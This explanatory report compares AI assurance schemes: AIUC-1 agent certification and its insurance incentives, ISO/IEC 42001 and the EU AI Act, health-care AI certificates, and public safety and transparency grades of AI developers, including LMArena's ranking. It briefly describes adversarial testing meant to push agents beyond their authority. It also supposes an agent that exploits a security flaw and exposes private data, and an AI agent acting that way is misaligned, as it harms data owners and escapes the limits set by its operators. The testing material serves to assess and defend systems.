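AIUC-1 is a certificate for AI agents, systems that can take actions such as issuing refunds or changing a customer's records. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a venture-backed US start-up, launched it in July 2025 as a package of a standard, audits and insurance (Insurance Journal, 2025). In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the cybersecurity executive Lenny Zeltser counts more than 50 controls, covering security, safety, reliability, accountability, data and privacy, and effects on society.

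In July 2026, AIUC sent its *Response to Consultation* to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system. The response gives the example of an agent that might make an unauthorised refund. The vendor would have to show that the agent can use only approved tools and stays within its transaction limits, and that the system records every tool use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority or open restricted data. The report would list the failures, the repairs and the results of retesting.

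Agents go through more than 5,000 simulated attacks, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*. This tests behaviour far more than an ISO/IEC 42001 audit does, but it can still miss rare failures. If an agent passed 5,000 random tests, its true failure rate could be as high as about 0.06%. At that rate, an agent handling a million similar requests a month would fail about 600 times. Tests designed by experts are harder than ordinary requests, so the real number might be much lower, but a determined attacker will look for whatever the testers missed.

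AIUC repeats the tests and revises the standard every quarter, which suits a technology that changes quickly. Sensiba, an accounting firm that audits for AIUC-1, says the updates incorporate new research and real incidents. But certificates from different quarters may be based on different requirements, and a vendor can replace the model behind its agent the day after a test. AIUC told the Financial Stability Board that a new model version should prompt a reassessment of the affected risks.

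Zeltser's more basic concern is that the standard doesn't define an AI agent, so vendors can choose which products to call agents and which to submit. A company could certify a cautious customer-service agent and also sell an uncertified one that has access to payment systems. Zeltser advises buyers to ask which tools, model versions and data the audit covered, and to ask for the latest quarterly results, because the certificate reflects only the yearly audit.

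Outside firms collect the evidence about a vendor's controls and write the reports. Schellman was the first to do so, followed by LRQA and Sensiba (provisionally approved). AIUC does the technical testing and issues the certificate. It also writes the standard, approves the auditors and sells insurance for the agents that pass. No single body has so many roles in ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

Sensiba says more than 250 security leaders from large companies back AIUC-1. They may influence what the standard requires, but they aren't a substitute for an independent body that could take away AIUC's right to certify.

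### What an insurer's money changes

AIUC's main answer to the conflict of interest is that it would lose money if certified agents caused damage. That would set it apart from the credit rating agencies, which kept their fees when bonds they had rated highly failed. There is a precedent in electrical safety, where fire insurers in the 1890s helped pay for the work that became Underwriters Laboratories.

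Suppose a certifier earns $40,000 for certifying an agent that has a 10% chance of causing a $1 million insured loss that year. The expected loss is $100,000. Leaving the insurance premium aside, a certifier that bears the whole loss ends up $60,000 worse off on average by passing the agent. If other insurers bear 90% of the loss, the certifier's expected share is $10,000, and it gains $30,000 on average. In this example, passing the agent is profitable unless the certifier bears at least 40% of the losses.

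Zeltser reports the founders' argument that losses on certified agents would hit AIUC directly. But traditional insurers back its policies, according to TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), and the more of the loss they carry, the less incentive AIUC has to certify carefully. These insurers have good reason to inspect AIUC's work, and they can withdraw if too many claims come in.

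The incentive also applies only to insured losses. A vendor can get the certificate without the insurance, and AIUC then risks only its reputation if the agent fails. Even with insurance, the policy pays only up to its limit, and the insurer loses nothing when an agent misleads someone who never makes a claim.

The voice-generation company ElevenLabs got the first insurance policy linked to AIUC-1 in February 2026. It covers financial losses from an agent's made-up answers and from data leaks. Rune Kvist, AIUC's chief executive, told Fortune (2025) that agents that pass the audit could get better terms, much as drivers with airbags get cheaper car insurance. Car insurers, however, have decades of accident records to help them set that discount. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026) reports that there is little history of claims for losses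 caused by AI, which makes the risk hard to price. Until there are more claims, nobody can use them to show that certified agents cause fewer losses than others.

Agents built on the same model could also fail together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 agents, each with a 1% chance of a claim in a year. If the failures are independent, the insurer should expect about 10 claims a year and will rarely see more than 20. If the agents all share one model and fail only when it has a fault, the average is still 10, but the insurer gets 1,000 claims at once in one year out of 100. Testing agents one at a time doesn't remove this danger. AIUC recommends that financial institutions track how many institutions depend on the same model, and it warns that relying on a few assurance providers can also lead many buyers into the same mistake.

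### Insurers' exclusions and the market for AI cover

Insurers can create demand for AI certificates by refusing to cover AI under ordinary policies. A general liability policy pays when a business injures someone or damages property, and many don't mention AI. Lawyers call this "silent" coverage, because a policyholder can argue that the policy covers whatever it doesn't exclude. Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* describes insurers moving away from silent coverage in cyber and professional policies, sometimes leaving gaps that no single policy fills.

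Verisk, which supplies standard policy wording to US insurers, has written three optional exclusions for generative AI. Its forms carry the name ISO but are unrelated to the standards organisation in Geneva. The broadest exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. Another removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. The third concerns injury and damage from a company's products or finished work. The insurer Berkley went further with an "absolute" exclusion that applies to almost any use of AI, written for policies that protect directors and professional firms.

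Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) reports that more insurers have asked state regulators for permission to use these exclusions, but Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's wording, did not know how many had adopted it. Alana McMullin, a lawyer who handles insurance disputes, expects some form of AI exclusion to spread quickly to most kinds of policy. She also sees a reason for insurers to hold back, since a policy that excludes AI is less attractive when nearly every business uses AI.

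Claims Journal found that cyber insurers have mostly kept AI in their policies and clarified the wording. QBE, for example, still pays if AI leads to an ordinary cyber incident. Coverage is less clear when there is no intruder. A company might give an AI agent access to its network to fix security flaws, and the agent might exploit one and expose private data. The company would have a loss, but perhaps not the kind of unauthorised access its policy describes.

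Specialist insurers are starting to fill these gaps. PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* lists Munich Re and the start-ups Corgi, Armilla, Mayflower Specialty and Embroker as selling separate AI liability policies, with limits from $2 million to $50 million. Annual premiums range from a few hundred dollars to several hundred thousand. Harbor, a firm that deals with the risks of AI agents, started in October 2026 with $10 million in funding (Insurance Journal, 2026, *Harbor Emerges From Stealth with $10M Funding to Handle AI-Agent Risk*). In November the insurer Cowbell began offering small businesses a policy for AI agents (Rosanes, 2026, *Cowbell launches standalone AI agent liability policy for SMEs*).

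If most of these insurers asked for AIUC-1, it could become as hard to avoid as SOC 2. But AIUC competes with them for customers, so they may not want to rely on its tests. They could more comfortably share a standard that no insurer owned.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 doesn't satisfy the EU AI Act

A company with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't assume that it complies with the EU AI Act, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard listed in the EU's Official Journal. European standards bodies write harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the Commission lists one in the Journal, authorities must presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers.

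ISO/IEC 42001 covers an organisation's general management of AI, and the organisation sets many of its own objectives. To protect people's health, safety and fundamental rights, the EU AI Act imposes specific duties on companies that provide high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants. A company could therefore follow its risk process faultlessly and still sell a screening tool that lacks the records or human oversight the Act requires.

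In July 2026 the European bodies CEN and CENELEC published the first standard meant to fill this gap, CEPA reports. It covers how providers of high-risk systems organise and document their quality controls. It will create a presumption of compliance only after the Commission formally recognises it, and even then only for the duties it covers. For example, a provider that followed it would still have to show by other means that its system was accurate enough. The EU has postponed many of the high-risk rules until 2027 and 2028, so there is some time left.

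The European standard may lead to fewer certificates than ISO/IEC 42001 has, because providers can assess their own compliance for most of the high-risk uses the Act lists, such as hiring and education. Business customers might still ask for a certificate, as they did with SOC 2. CEPA expects companies to adopt both standards, ISO/IEC 42001 for customers around the world and the European standard to comply with European law. Small vendors may struggle to pay for two sets of consultants and auditors, though large companies can afford them.

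### The case for one connecting certificate

The Digital Trust Council, which published Papakonstantinou and colleagues' paper, thinks one certificate could link such schemes. The paper compares ten instruments, from UNESCO's recommendations on AI to a Swiss consumer mark called the Digital Trust Label, and rates each "strong", "partial" or "none" on several points. It rates ISO/IEC 42001 "strong" on independent assurance but "none" on attention to real-world impact, where no instrument is rated "strong". Six of the ten are rated "none" as market signals, and only the Swiss label is rated "strong".

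Papakonstantinou and colleagues propose a certificate with several tiers, partly modelled on LEED, a rating system for green buildings. The lowest tier would rely on evidence that responsible companies already collect, such as test results and incident records. Higher tiers would require proof of benefit. For example, the maker of an AI tutor might have to show both that the tutor gave no harmful answers and that pupils learned more.

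The Council wants to become a certifier, so it would benefit if readers concluded that a certificate is missing. The choice of instruments and criteria also favours that conclusion. The comparison leaves out AIUC-1, which tests behaviour and is linked to insurance. Schemes are also rated lower for not proving benefit, although the paper acknowledges that most were never meant to. This objection applies less to the ratings for independent assurance, which the schemes are meant to provide.

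Proof of benefit would be useful but expensive. To show that an AI tutor helped, a company would need to compare pupils who used it with similar pupils who didn't, and the result might not hold in another school. The paper proposes starting with what companies can measure now and raising the requirements later. That is workable, though the lower tiers would look much like existing certificates.

A connecting certificate would reduce the number of audits only if buyers accepted it in place of the others. A vendor that now needs three reports would then need one, but it would need four if buyers kept asking for the original three. Papakonstantinou and colleagues accept that a certificate has little commercial force unless purchasing departments, insurers or regulators act on it.

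### Rivals or complements

A bank buying a customer-service agent from a small vendor could ask for all three existing reports, and each would give the bank different information.

| | SOC 2 | ISO/IEC 42001 | AIUC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the bank learns | How the vendor protects data | How the vendor manages AI | How the agent behaved in tests |
| Who writes the standard | AICPA | ISO and IEC | AIUC |
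| Who issues the result | Accounting firms | Private certifiers | AIUC, with evidence from outside auditors |
| Who approves or oversees the auditors | US states license them, and peers review their work | National accreditation bodies | AIUC |
| Who pays | The vendor | The vendor | The vendor |

None of these would show whether the bank had set up the agent properly in its own systems. In its advice to financial regulators, AIUC recommends that each institution check its own use of an agent, whatever certificates the supplier holds. A hospital that buys a medical model has the same problem.

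The three therefore complement one another in what they cover, and the firms that sell them say so. Drata sells software that helps vendors prepare for audits, and its announcement *New Framework Support* (2026) presents AIUC-1 as adding the technical tests that ISO/IEC 42001 lacks. Drata earns more when its customers need more certificates, but Zeltser, a critic of AIUC, also advises buyers to look for both. An auditor such as Schellman can work on both, which lets a vendor reuse some of the evidence.

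The certificates compete for a vendor's budget. A start-up that can afford only one audit will probably choose SOC 2 because most of its customers already ask for it, even if its agent's behaviour is the bigger risk. Zeltser thinks the clearest reason to get AIUC-1 is that buyers want it. But few buyers will want it until they have heard of it, which gives the older certificates an advantage unrelated to how well they measure AI.

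Other tests of AI agents would compete more directly with AIUC-1. An insurer could develop its own, or an established certifier could offer one under an accreditation body's supervision. A vendor might then choose the easiest test to pass, unless its customers insisted on a particular one or its insurer charged a higher premium if the test was lenient.

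## Health care: from one planned network of testing labs to competing certificates

For about a year, American hospitals seemed likely to get a single system for testing medical AI. The Coalition for Health AI (CHAI), a non-profit group of hospital systems, technology companies and others, planned a national network of laboratories that would test products before hospitals bought them. CHAI dropped the plan in 2025, and several organisations now offer certificates instead. Most certificates cover how a hospital or developer manages AI, so hospitals still have to check for themselves whether a product works on their patients.

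### The plan for 30 laboratories

*A Nationwide Network of Health AI Assurance Laboratories* (Shah, Halamka and colleagues, 2024) argued that hospitals had guidance on evaluating AI but no public, nationwide way of applying it. Brian Anderson, one of the nine authors, became CHAI's chief executive. Two others were federal officials. Micky Tripathi coordinated health IT at the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), and Troy Tazbaz led digital health at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Both sat on CHAI's board as non-voting members.

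CHAI expected to have about 30 laboratories and to publish a report card on each model in an open registry, according to Healthcare Innovation's *CHAI Envisions Federated Network of 30 Assurance Labs*. The laboratories were to be at member institutions such as Duke, the Mayo Clinic and Stanford. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI's AI oversight ambitions falter with scrapped AI labs* reports that the founding hospital systems pledged $1.25 million. The Biden administration liked the idea because the FDA lacked the staff to do the testing itself. In September 2024 the deputy health secretary announced that the government would launch a network of laboratories, though Anderson said at the time that he didn't know what the announcement meant.

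The nearest thing to a working laboratory appeared in May 2025, for models that deal with heart failure. The medical schools at Mount Sinai in New York and Morehouse in Atlanta supplied patient records without names. A vendor could run its model on those records inside a secure system built by the company BeeKeeperAI, which would measure the model's performance.

Such a test measures accuracy on patients at the hospitals that supply the records. The BeeKeeperAI partnership could not check a model on a prospective buyer's patients, as Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI collaborators open shop to validate algorithms* noted. Anderson wanted the 30 laboratories to cover the country's different regions and populations, so a buyer might have found results for patients similar to its own. But only hospitals that supplied data would have learned how a product did on their own patients.

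### Competitors as judges

Critics objected that large companies and hospital systems would judge their smaller rivals. Republican lawmakers complained in June 2024 about Google and Microsoft's role in CHAI, and the venture-capital firm a16z argued that established companies would gain control over who could enter the market. Tripathi and Tazbaz left CHAI's board in July. Fox reports in *Republicans want changes from HHS on AI assurance labs* that four Republican members of Congress asked HHS later that year to withdraw its support for the laboratories.

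The conflict of interest was real. Duke, for example, has developed its own sepsis tool, Sepsis Watch, so a Duke laboratory could have ended up testing a competitor's product. Some start-ups had also agreed to share revenue with CHAI instead of paying a membership fee, according to one of them that spoke to Fierce Healthcare. This would give CHAI a financial interest in their sales. CHAI reported in January 2026 that 75% of its members described themselves as industry and that 24% of those were start-ups. That makes start-ups about 18% of all members, but a membership count doesn't show who made the decisions.

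Under President Trump, HHS turned against CHAI. In October 2025, deputy secretary Jim O'Neill and FDA commissioner Marty Makary accused the Biden administration of "regulatory outsourcing" in a Washington Examiner article, *Harnessing AI to make America healthy again*. They wrote that the administration had given CHAI and its backers the power to regulate start-ups, and that HHS would not make taxpayers fund the laboratories. O'Neill also told Politico that CHAI was a potential "cartel" that could pressure start-ups to join, according to *Trump administration seeks to sideline healthcare AI coalition* in Becker's Hospital Review.

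In the same interview O'Neill stressed that CHAI had no regulatory authority, which is hard to reconcile with the article. CHAI never had the power to keep a product off the market, and the Biden administration said in its final plan only that HHS might consider rules to support private testing. The objection is stronger when applied to what could have followed. If HHS had required hospitals to buy only products that a CHAI laboratory had passed, CHAI might have become as hard to displace as the credit rating agencies that the SEC recognised.

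Anderson replied that CHAI wanted to build trust through transparency and was neither a regulator nor a gatekeeper. He said he had met officials at their request and that the attack had surprised him. Microsoft and Amazon left CHAI after the article appeared, but Anderson said no hospital or other care provider did.

### Why the network didn't form

Anderson told Fierce Healthcare that the idea of the laboratories had collapsed near the start of Trump's second term, months before the public quarrel, so the article came too late to have caused it. He attributed the collapse to what hospitals told him. One of the country's richest hospitals was already spending millions of dollars a year to oversee a handful of models, and hospitals were more interested in monitoring products after buying them than in testing them beforehand. The loss of a friendly administration probably mattered too, because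 it removed the most likely source of public money or a legal requirement.

CHAI had also never settled who would pay. When about 80 people from its member organisations met in October 2024, they were still asking who the laboratories' customers would be and how poorer hospitals would get the results. Each possible payer had a reason not to pay. A vendor could pay for a test and have a bad result appear in a public registry. A hospital could read the report card for free once someone else had paid, and it would still need to test the product on its own patients.

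CHAI turned instead to companies that sell software for managing AI inside hospitals, and called them "assurance resource providers". Selling this software is a different service from independent testing, although Anderson described the change as one of "naming conventions". In February 2026, CHAI told these companies to stop describing themselves as CHAI-certified.

### Certificates for hospitals, developers and products

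CHAI had more success with the Joint Commission, a partner that hospitals already knew. The non-profit inspects and accredits most American hospitals. It partnered with CHAI in June 2025 and a year later launched a voluntary certificate for the responsible use of AI, drawing on CHAI's guides. The certificate covers the organisation and not the AI products it uses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Joint Commission launches voluntary AI certification program for healthcare organizations*. Healthcare Dive reports that hospitals pay a fee based on their type and size.

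The first holder was Hackensack Meridian Health, which runs 18 hospitals in New Jersey and announced its certificate in July 2026. According to Digital Health Insights' *Hackensack Meridian earns first Joint Commission AI certification* (2026), the inspector picked an AI tool from the hospital's inventory and asked for the vendor's contract, the data staff had used to evaluate the tool, and the steps they had taken to introduce it. The inspector also asked the people who used the tool whether it helped them and whether they followed it blindly. The process took three weeks, but Hackensack had been running its own system for overseeing AI for four years, so a hospital starting from nothing would probably need much longer.

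URAC, another non-profit accreditor, started its programme in September 2025 with separate tracks for developers and users of AI. Reviewers see anonymous applications, so an applicant's reputation shouldn't help. Developers have to describe how they test a model before release and how they deal with declining accuracy. Hospitals and other users have to explain how they will test a tool in their own setting and make sure it suits their patients. Fierce Healthcare reported that about ten organisations had signed up by the end of 2025. *First Organizations Earn URAC's AI Accreditation*, by Raths, reports that the first three organisations, none of them a hospital, passed in August 2026. They were a company that helps health plans manage care, a consulting firm and a specialty pharmacy.

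The Consumer Technology Association, a trade group, has published a standard for AI products that make predictions. Developers declare their own compliance, which saves them the cost of an audit. But the association doesn't know how many developers use the standard, and buyers have only the vendor's word that a product meets it.

Radiology has its own schemes. In 2024 the American College of Radiology began recognising practices that keep an inventory of their AI tools and monitor the tools' performance. Radiology Business' *ACR expands programs to help radiology practices integrate and trust AI* counted 22 health systems with 965 facilities in the scheme. In December 2026 the College announced a fuller accreditation, which includes testing each tool locally before use. It will begin with ten pilot sites in early 2027, according to Imaging Technology News' *ACR Creates Radiology Facility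 AI Accreditation Program* (2026).

| Programme | What it covers | Who checks | Uptake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint Commission and CHAI | A hospital or health system | A Joint Commission inspector | First holder in July 2026 |
| URAC | A developer or a user of AI | URAC's reviewers | First three holders in August 2026 |
| Consumer Technology Association | A product | The developer itself | Unknown |
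| College of Radiology, recognition | A radiology practice | The College | 22 health systems at one count |
| College of Radiology, accreditation | A radiology facility | The College | Ten pilot sites in early 2027 |

Other organizations are competing for the same customers. DirectTrust, a non-profit for health-data exchange, accredited the software company ZeOmega (2026) under a scheme based on the US government's voluntary framework for AI risks. The American Heart Association is working with the company Dandelion Health on a laboratory for AI that predicts heart disease and related conditions. The laboratory is the closest of the new projects to CHAI's original idea, because it tests the models themselves.

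### Choosing a sepsis tool

Suppose a hospital that admits 1,000 patients a month wants software to warn staff of sepsis. At the hospitals where the vendor tested its tool, 10% of patients had sepsis. The tool caught 80% of them and wrongly flagged 10% of the other patients. The buyer's patients are generally healthier, and only 3% get sepsis.

| For every 1,000 patients | Vendor's test hospitals | The buyer, if the tool is equally accurate | The buyer, if the tool catches only 60% |
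|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 30 | 30 |
| Cases caught | 80 | 24 | 18 |
| False alarms | 90 | 97 | 97 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 20% | 16% |

Even if the tool is as accurate as advertised, the buyer's nurses will get about four false alarms for every real one and may start to ignore the alarms. The College of Radiology offers a calculator that makes this kind of adjustment for imaging products. The results in the last column are worse, because the tool misses 12 of the 30 patients with sepsis. That could happen if, for example, the hospital orders blood tests later than the vendor's test hospitals did.

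The hospital couldn't learn from any of the certificates which of the last two columns to expect. If the hospital has the Joint Commission's certificate, it probably has a sound procedure for making the choice. An inspector might select the sepsis tool and go through its paperwork, but wouldn't measure how many cases it catches. If the vendor has URAC's developer accreditation, the hospital can expect that the vendor has tested the tool and will disclose its limitations. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, which the health software company Net Health (2026) holds, would show that the vendor has a system for managing AI. The radiology programmes don't apply, because the tool reads patients' records, not scans.

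URAC's standards for users come closest to providing the missing information. They include testing the tool in the user's own setting and verifying that it suits the population (Griffin, 2026, *URAC Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare (AIHC) Accreditation*). But URAC warns that its accreditation does not certify that an AI system is safe or effective. The hospital has to run the test and decide whether the result is good enough.

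It could do so by running the tool for two months without showing the alarms to staff. About 60 of the 2,000 patients would have sepsis. If the tool caught 48 of them, or 80%, its true detection rate at this hospital would probably be between 70% and 90%. The hospital should also check how many alarms came before doctors suspected sepsis, because a later alarm adds little.

A rural hospital with 100 admissions a month would need 20 months to collect as many cases. Robert Califf, then the FDA commissioner and a supporter of the laboratories, said AI needs validating in the setting where people use it, according to Axios' *Hospitals size up ways to ensure their AI works* (2024). Small hospitals are the least able to do this validation alone. They could pool their patients' data with similar hospitals nearby, and a regional laboratory could have organised that.

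### Whether one scheme could still dominate

The Joint Commission has the best chance, because it already accredits or certifies more than 22,000 health care organisations, compared with nearly 1,100 accredited by URAC. Hospitals can also use its accreditation to show that they meet the conditions for payment by Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older people.

The AI certificate is optional and separate from that accreditation. But the guidance behind it will probably influence future accreditation requirements, according to the National Law Review. If the Joint Commission added a few of the AI requirements to its ordinary inspections, thousands of hospitals would have to meet them without a new law. The Joint Commission couldn't make them very demanding, though, because hospitals could switch to another accreditor that Medicare accepts.

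URAC would need more help from governments. Its president, Shawn Griffin, describes a "chicken and egg" problem in which few organisations seek accreditation unless regulators require it, and regulators seldom require it when few organisations have it. More than 20 states have asked URAC about the programme, and the Affordable Care Act set a precedent by requiring accreditation for health plans sold on its insurance exchanges.

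Even if every hospital had the Joint Commission's certificate, the market for testing products would still be open. CHAI may have more influence there through the "model card" it designed, a short standard description of an AI model, than it would have had through laboratories. At least one of its partner companies already produces these cards for hospitals. If inspectors routinely ask hospitals for evidence about their tools, hospitals will ask vendors for it. The card could then become a de facto standard, as SOC 2 did, although its accuracy figures would still come from other hospitals' patients.

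## Public grades and rankings of AI developers

A few nonprofits and universities publicly grade the leading AI developers on how safely they work and how much they disclose. The developers don't pay for these grades and get them whether they want them or not, whereas a hospital or software vendor chooses whether to apply for a certificate. The ratings agree only in part. LMArena, which ranks models by capability, became a common reference, and developers learned to test many versions of a model on it before choosing which to release.

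### Three sets of grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies in July 2026 on 37 indicators, from safety tests before release to the treatment of whistleblowers. The Institute's staff gathered public documents, news reports and test results, and sent each company a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, then gave letter grades in the areas they knew best. The six areas count equally towards the overall grade, but each expert decides how much weight to give the indicators within an area.

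The Institute's largest donation came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. The Institute also campaigns, which affects what it grades. One indicator records whether a company endorsed a call the Institute organised in October 2025 to prohibit superintelligence. Another, in the same area of the grading, records whether the company answered the Institute's survey. If reviewers weighted all indicators in that area equally, these two would make up about 3% of the overall grade, too little to explain the large gaps between companies.

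*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measures only how much developers disclose. It scores 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each. Thirty-four concern what goes into a model, such as training data and computing power, 30 concern the model itself, and 36 concern its use. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89.4% of the time. Stanford leads the project, with researchers from Berkeley, Princeton and MIT. The paper lists its authors' ties to AI companies, including one author who joined Google after the scores were final.

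SaferAI, a nonprofit, grades safety frameworks, the documents in which developers set out how they will manage catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Each criterion has a fixed weight, and the four groups of criteria count equally. SaferAI also helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third with 24%. The paper discloses this, but SaferAI's involvement makes G42's high rank less convincing.

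The table shows the companies that both the Institute and the Transparency Index graded.

| Company | AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Transparency Index, 2025 (out of 100) | SaferAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | 46 | 34% |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | 35 | 33% |
| Google | C (2.01) | 41 | 20% |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | 31 | 21% |
| Alibaba | D- (0.87) | 26 | Not rated |
| xAI | F (0.65) | 14 | 16% |
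| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | 32 | Not rated |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | 18 | Not rated |

The SaferAI scores cover Anthropic's May 2025 framework, which the company replaced in February 2026. SaferAI has since updated its ratings, most recently in July. The three companies with the highest transparency scores, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), appear in neither of the other two ratings.

Small differences in these scores mean little. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+, though one sentence in the Institute's report calls it a C+. If four reviewers graded an area and one of them gave OpenAI a B instead of a C, its average in that area would rise by 0.25 and its overall score by about 0.04, enough for a C+.

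Fixed weights are more consistent, but someone has to choose them, and the choice can change the ranking. SaferAI weights its four groups of criteria equally, which puts Anthropic one percentage point ahead of OpenAI. If the two groups on identifying and analysing risks counted for 30% each and the other two for 20% each, OpenAI would lead by half a point.

### How far the grades agree

Spearman's rank correlation measures how closely two rankings match. It is 1 if they are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. For n companies, where d is the difference between a company's two ranks, the formula is:

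ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

| Company | Rank for safety | Rank for transparency | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Google | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Meta | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Alibaba | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| xAI | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek | 7 | 4 | 9 |
| Mistral | 8 | 7 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 18, so ρ = 1 − (6 × 18) / (8 × 63) ≈ 0.79. This correlation is fairly high, but with only eight companies, each one affects it heavily. DeepSeek alone accounts for half of the 18, and without it the correlation would be 0.93.

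DeepSeek's two ranks differ mainly because the ratings cover different things. DeepSeek earns points for transparency because anyone can download its models and it disclosed the size of its training data and the hardware it used. The Institute's reviewers wanted a safety framework and a plan for controlling more powerful systems, and DeepSeek had published neither.

Grades also depend on how much weight a rater gives each subject. Training data and computing power make up a large part of the Transparency Index, and Anthropic and OpenAI each got at most 3 of the 34 points for what goes into a model. The Institute hardly considers these subjects, so the two companies lose little in its grades by being secretive about them.

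The ratings also use different evidence for the same subject. The Transparency Index gives a company a point for disclosing a whistleblower protection policy. The Institute's reviewers also looked at how companies had treated employees who spoke out. They found Meta's policy reasonable on paper but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. The dates also differ, as the Transparency Index covers models that were current in May 2025, while the Institute collected evidence until June 2026.

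SaferAI's ranking has a correlation of 0.9 with the Institute's across the five companies they share, and 0.54 with the Transparency Index across six shared companies. The 0.9 overstates the agreement between independent judges, because the Institute uses SaferAI's criteria and some of its evidence when grading safety frameworks, though the Institute's own reviewers decide the grades.

Investors have had the same trouble with ESG ratings, which grade companies on their environmental, social and governance records. *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) compared six major ESG raters. The correlation between two raters' scores averaged 0.54 and ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, whereas the big credit rating agencies' grades have correlations above 0.9. The paper traced 56% of the disagreement to raters judging the same subject by different evidence, 38% to their covering different subjects,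 and only 6% to their weighting subjects differently.

If AI ratings are like the ratings Berg and colleagues studied, agreeing on a list of subjects and weights would remove less than half of the disagreement. Raters would also have to agree on what counts as evidence of, say, good protection for whistleblowers. Berg and colleagues also found that a rater that thinks well of a company overall tends to score it higher on individual subjects. The Institute's reviewers judge a whole area at once, so they are more exposed to this problem than researchers who answer 100 yes-or-no questions.

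Several AI ratings can continue side by side because readers can consult them all for free and developers don't have to choose one. But a rater with no customers can easily stop. AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that also scored developers, was last updated in September 2025. Rating developers is laborious, and the 2025 Transparency Index took a year. AI may reduce the work. Wan and colleagues had an AI agent search for disclosures by six companies. On average, for 13 of the 100 indicators, the agent found relevant information that people had missed, and for 8 it missed information that people had found. Experts still had to check its findings, because some only looked relevant.

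### LMArena and private testing

On Arena (formerly LMArena), a visitor enters a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. Software turns the votes into a score for each model. If one model's score is D points higher than another's, its expected share of the votes between them is 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). A model with a 100-point lead is therefore expected to win about 64% of the votes.

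*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) calls LMArena's ranking the "go-to leaderboard" for comparing the most capable systems. The Future of Life Institute uses it to help decide which companies to grade. All models appear on one scale, so each new model makes the ranking more useful to readers, and each new reader gives developers more reason to submit their models. No safety rating has an equally simple common measure. LMArena began as a research project at Berkeley, became a company in 2025 and raised $100 million that year. It also sells evaluations to AI developers, so companies it ranks can be its customers.

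*The Leaderboard Illusion* found that a few developers could privately test several versions of a model, release the best one and leave the others' scores unpublished. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. This resembles ratings shopping, except that the developer chooses among its own models instead of among raters.

The study also found that large developers got far more data from the site. Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of it, while 83 models with downloadable weights together received about 30%. To measure the data's effect, the researchers trained a model with and without it. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from similar questions, rose from 23.5% without LMArena data to 49.9% with the larger amount they tried. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes with the developers they criticised, but LMArena did not deny that private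 testing took place.

According to The Decoder, LMArena replied that it ranked only the model a developer finally released and tried to meet every developer's request for tests, and it disputed that submitting more versions automatically gave an advantage. The software developer Simon Willison objected that LMArena had skipped the most interesting point, which was that developers could still pick the version with the highest score and quietly withdraw the rest.

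After 2,000 votes in evenly matched contests, chance typically moves a model's score by about 8 points. If a developer tests 27 equally good versions with 2,000 votes each, the luckiest will look about 16 points better than it is. A 16-point lead means winning only about 52% of votes, but it could still decide a close race. LMArena argued in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that fresh votes after release quickly remove this bias. If the old votes still count, 2,000 new ones would halve the bias to about 8 points, and 18,000 would reduce it to less than 2.

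Collecting more votes doesn't make a leaderboard ranking accurate for a released model if voters prefer the version that was tested. In April 2025, an experimental version of Llama 4 that Meta had tuned for conversation reached second place on LMArena's leaderboard. The downloadable version ranked 32nd when LMArena added it. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had submitted a customised model.

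After the study, LMArena promised to state that every developer may test several versions and to mark models it has retired. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, it would label the score "provisional" until 2,000 new votes had come in after release. These changes make the ranking fairer between developers, but they don't require anyone to publish the scores of rejected versions. A developer can also avoid the label by testing exactly ten. The top scorer among ten equally good versions would score about 12 points too high by luck, three quarters of the advantage from testing 27.

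Even an accurate score shows only what voters prefer. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive typical users find the answers to typical questions, not how well a model handles long tasks with serious consequences. A hospital choosing a model to summarise patient records would learn little from a high rank.

### Whether grades change what companies do

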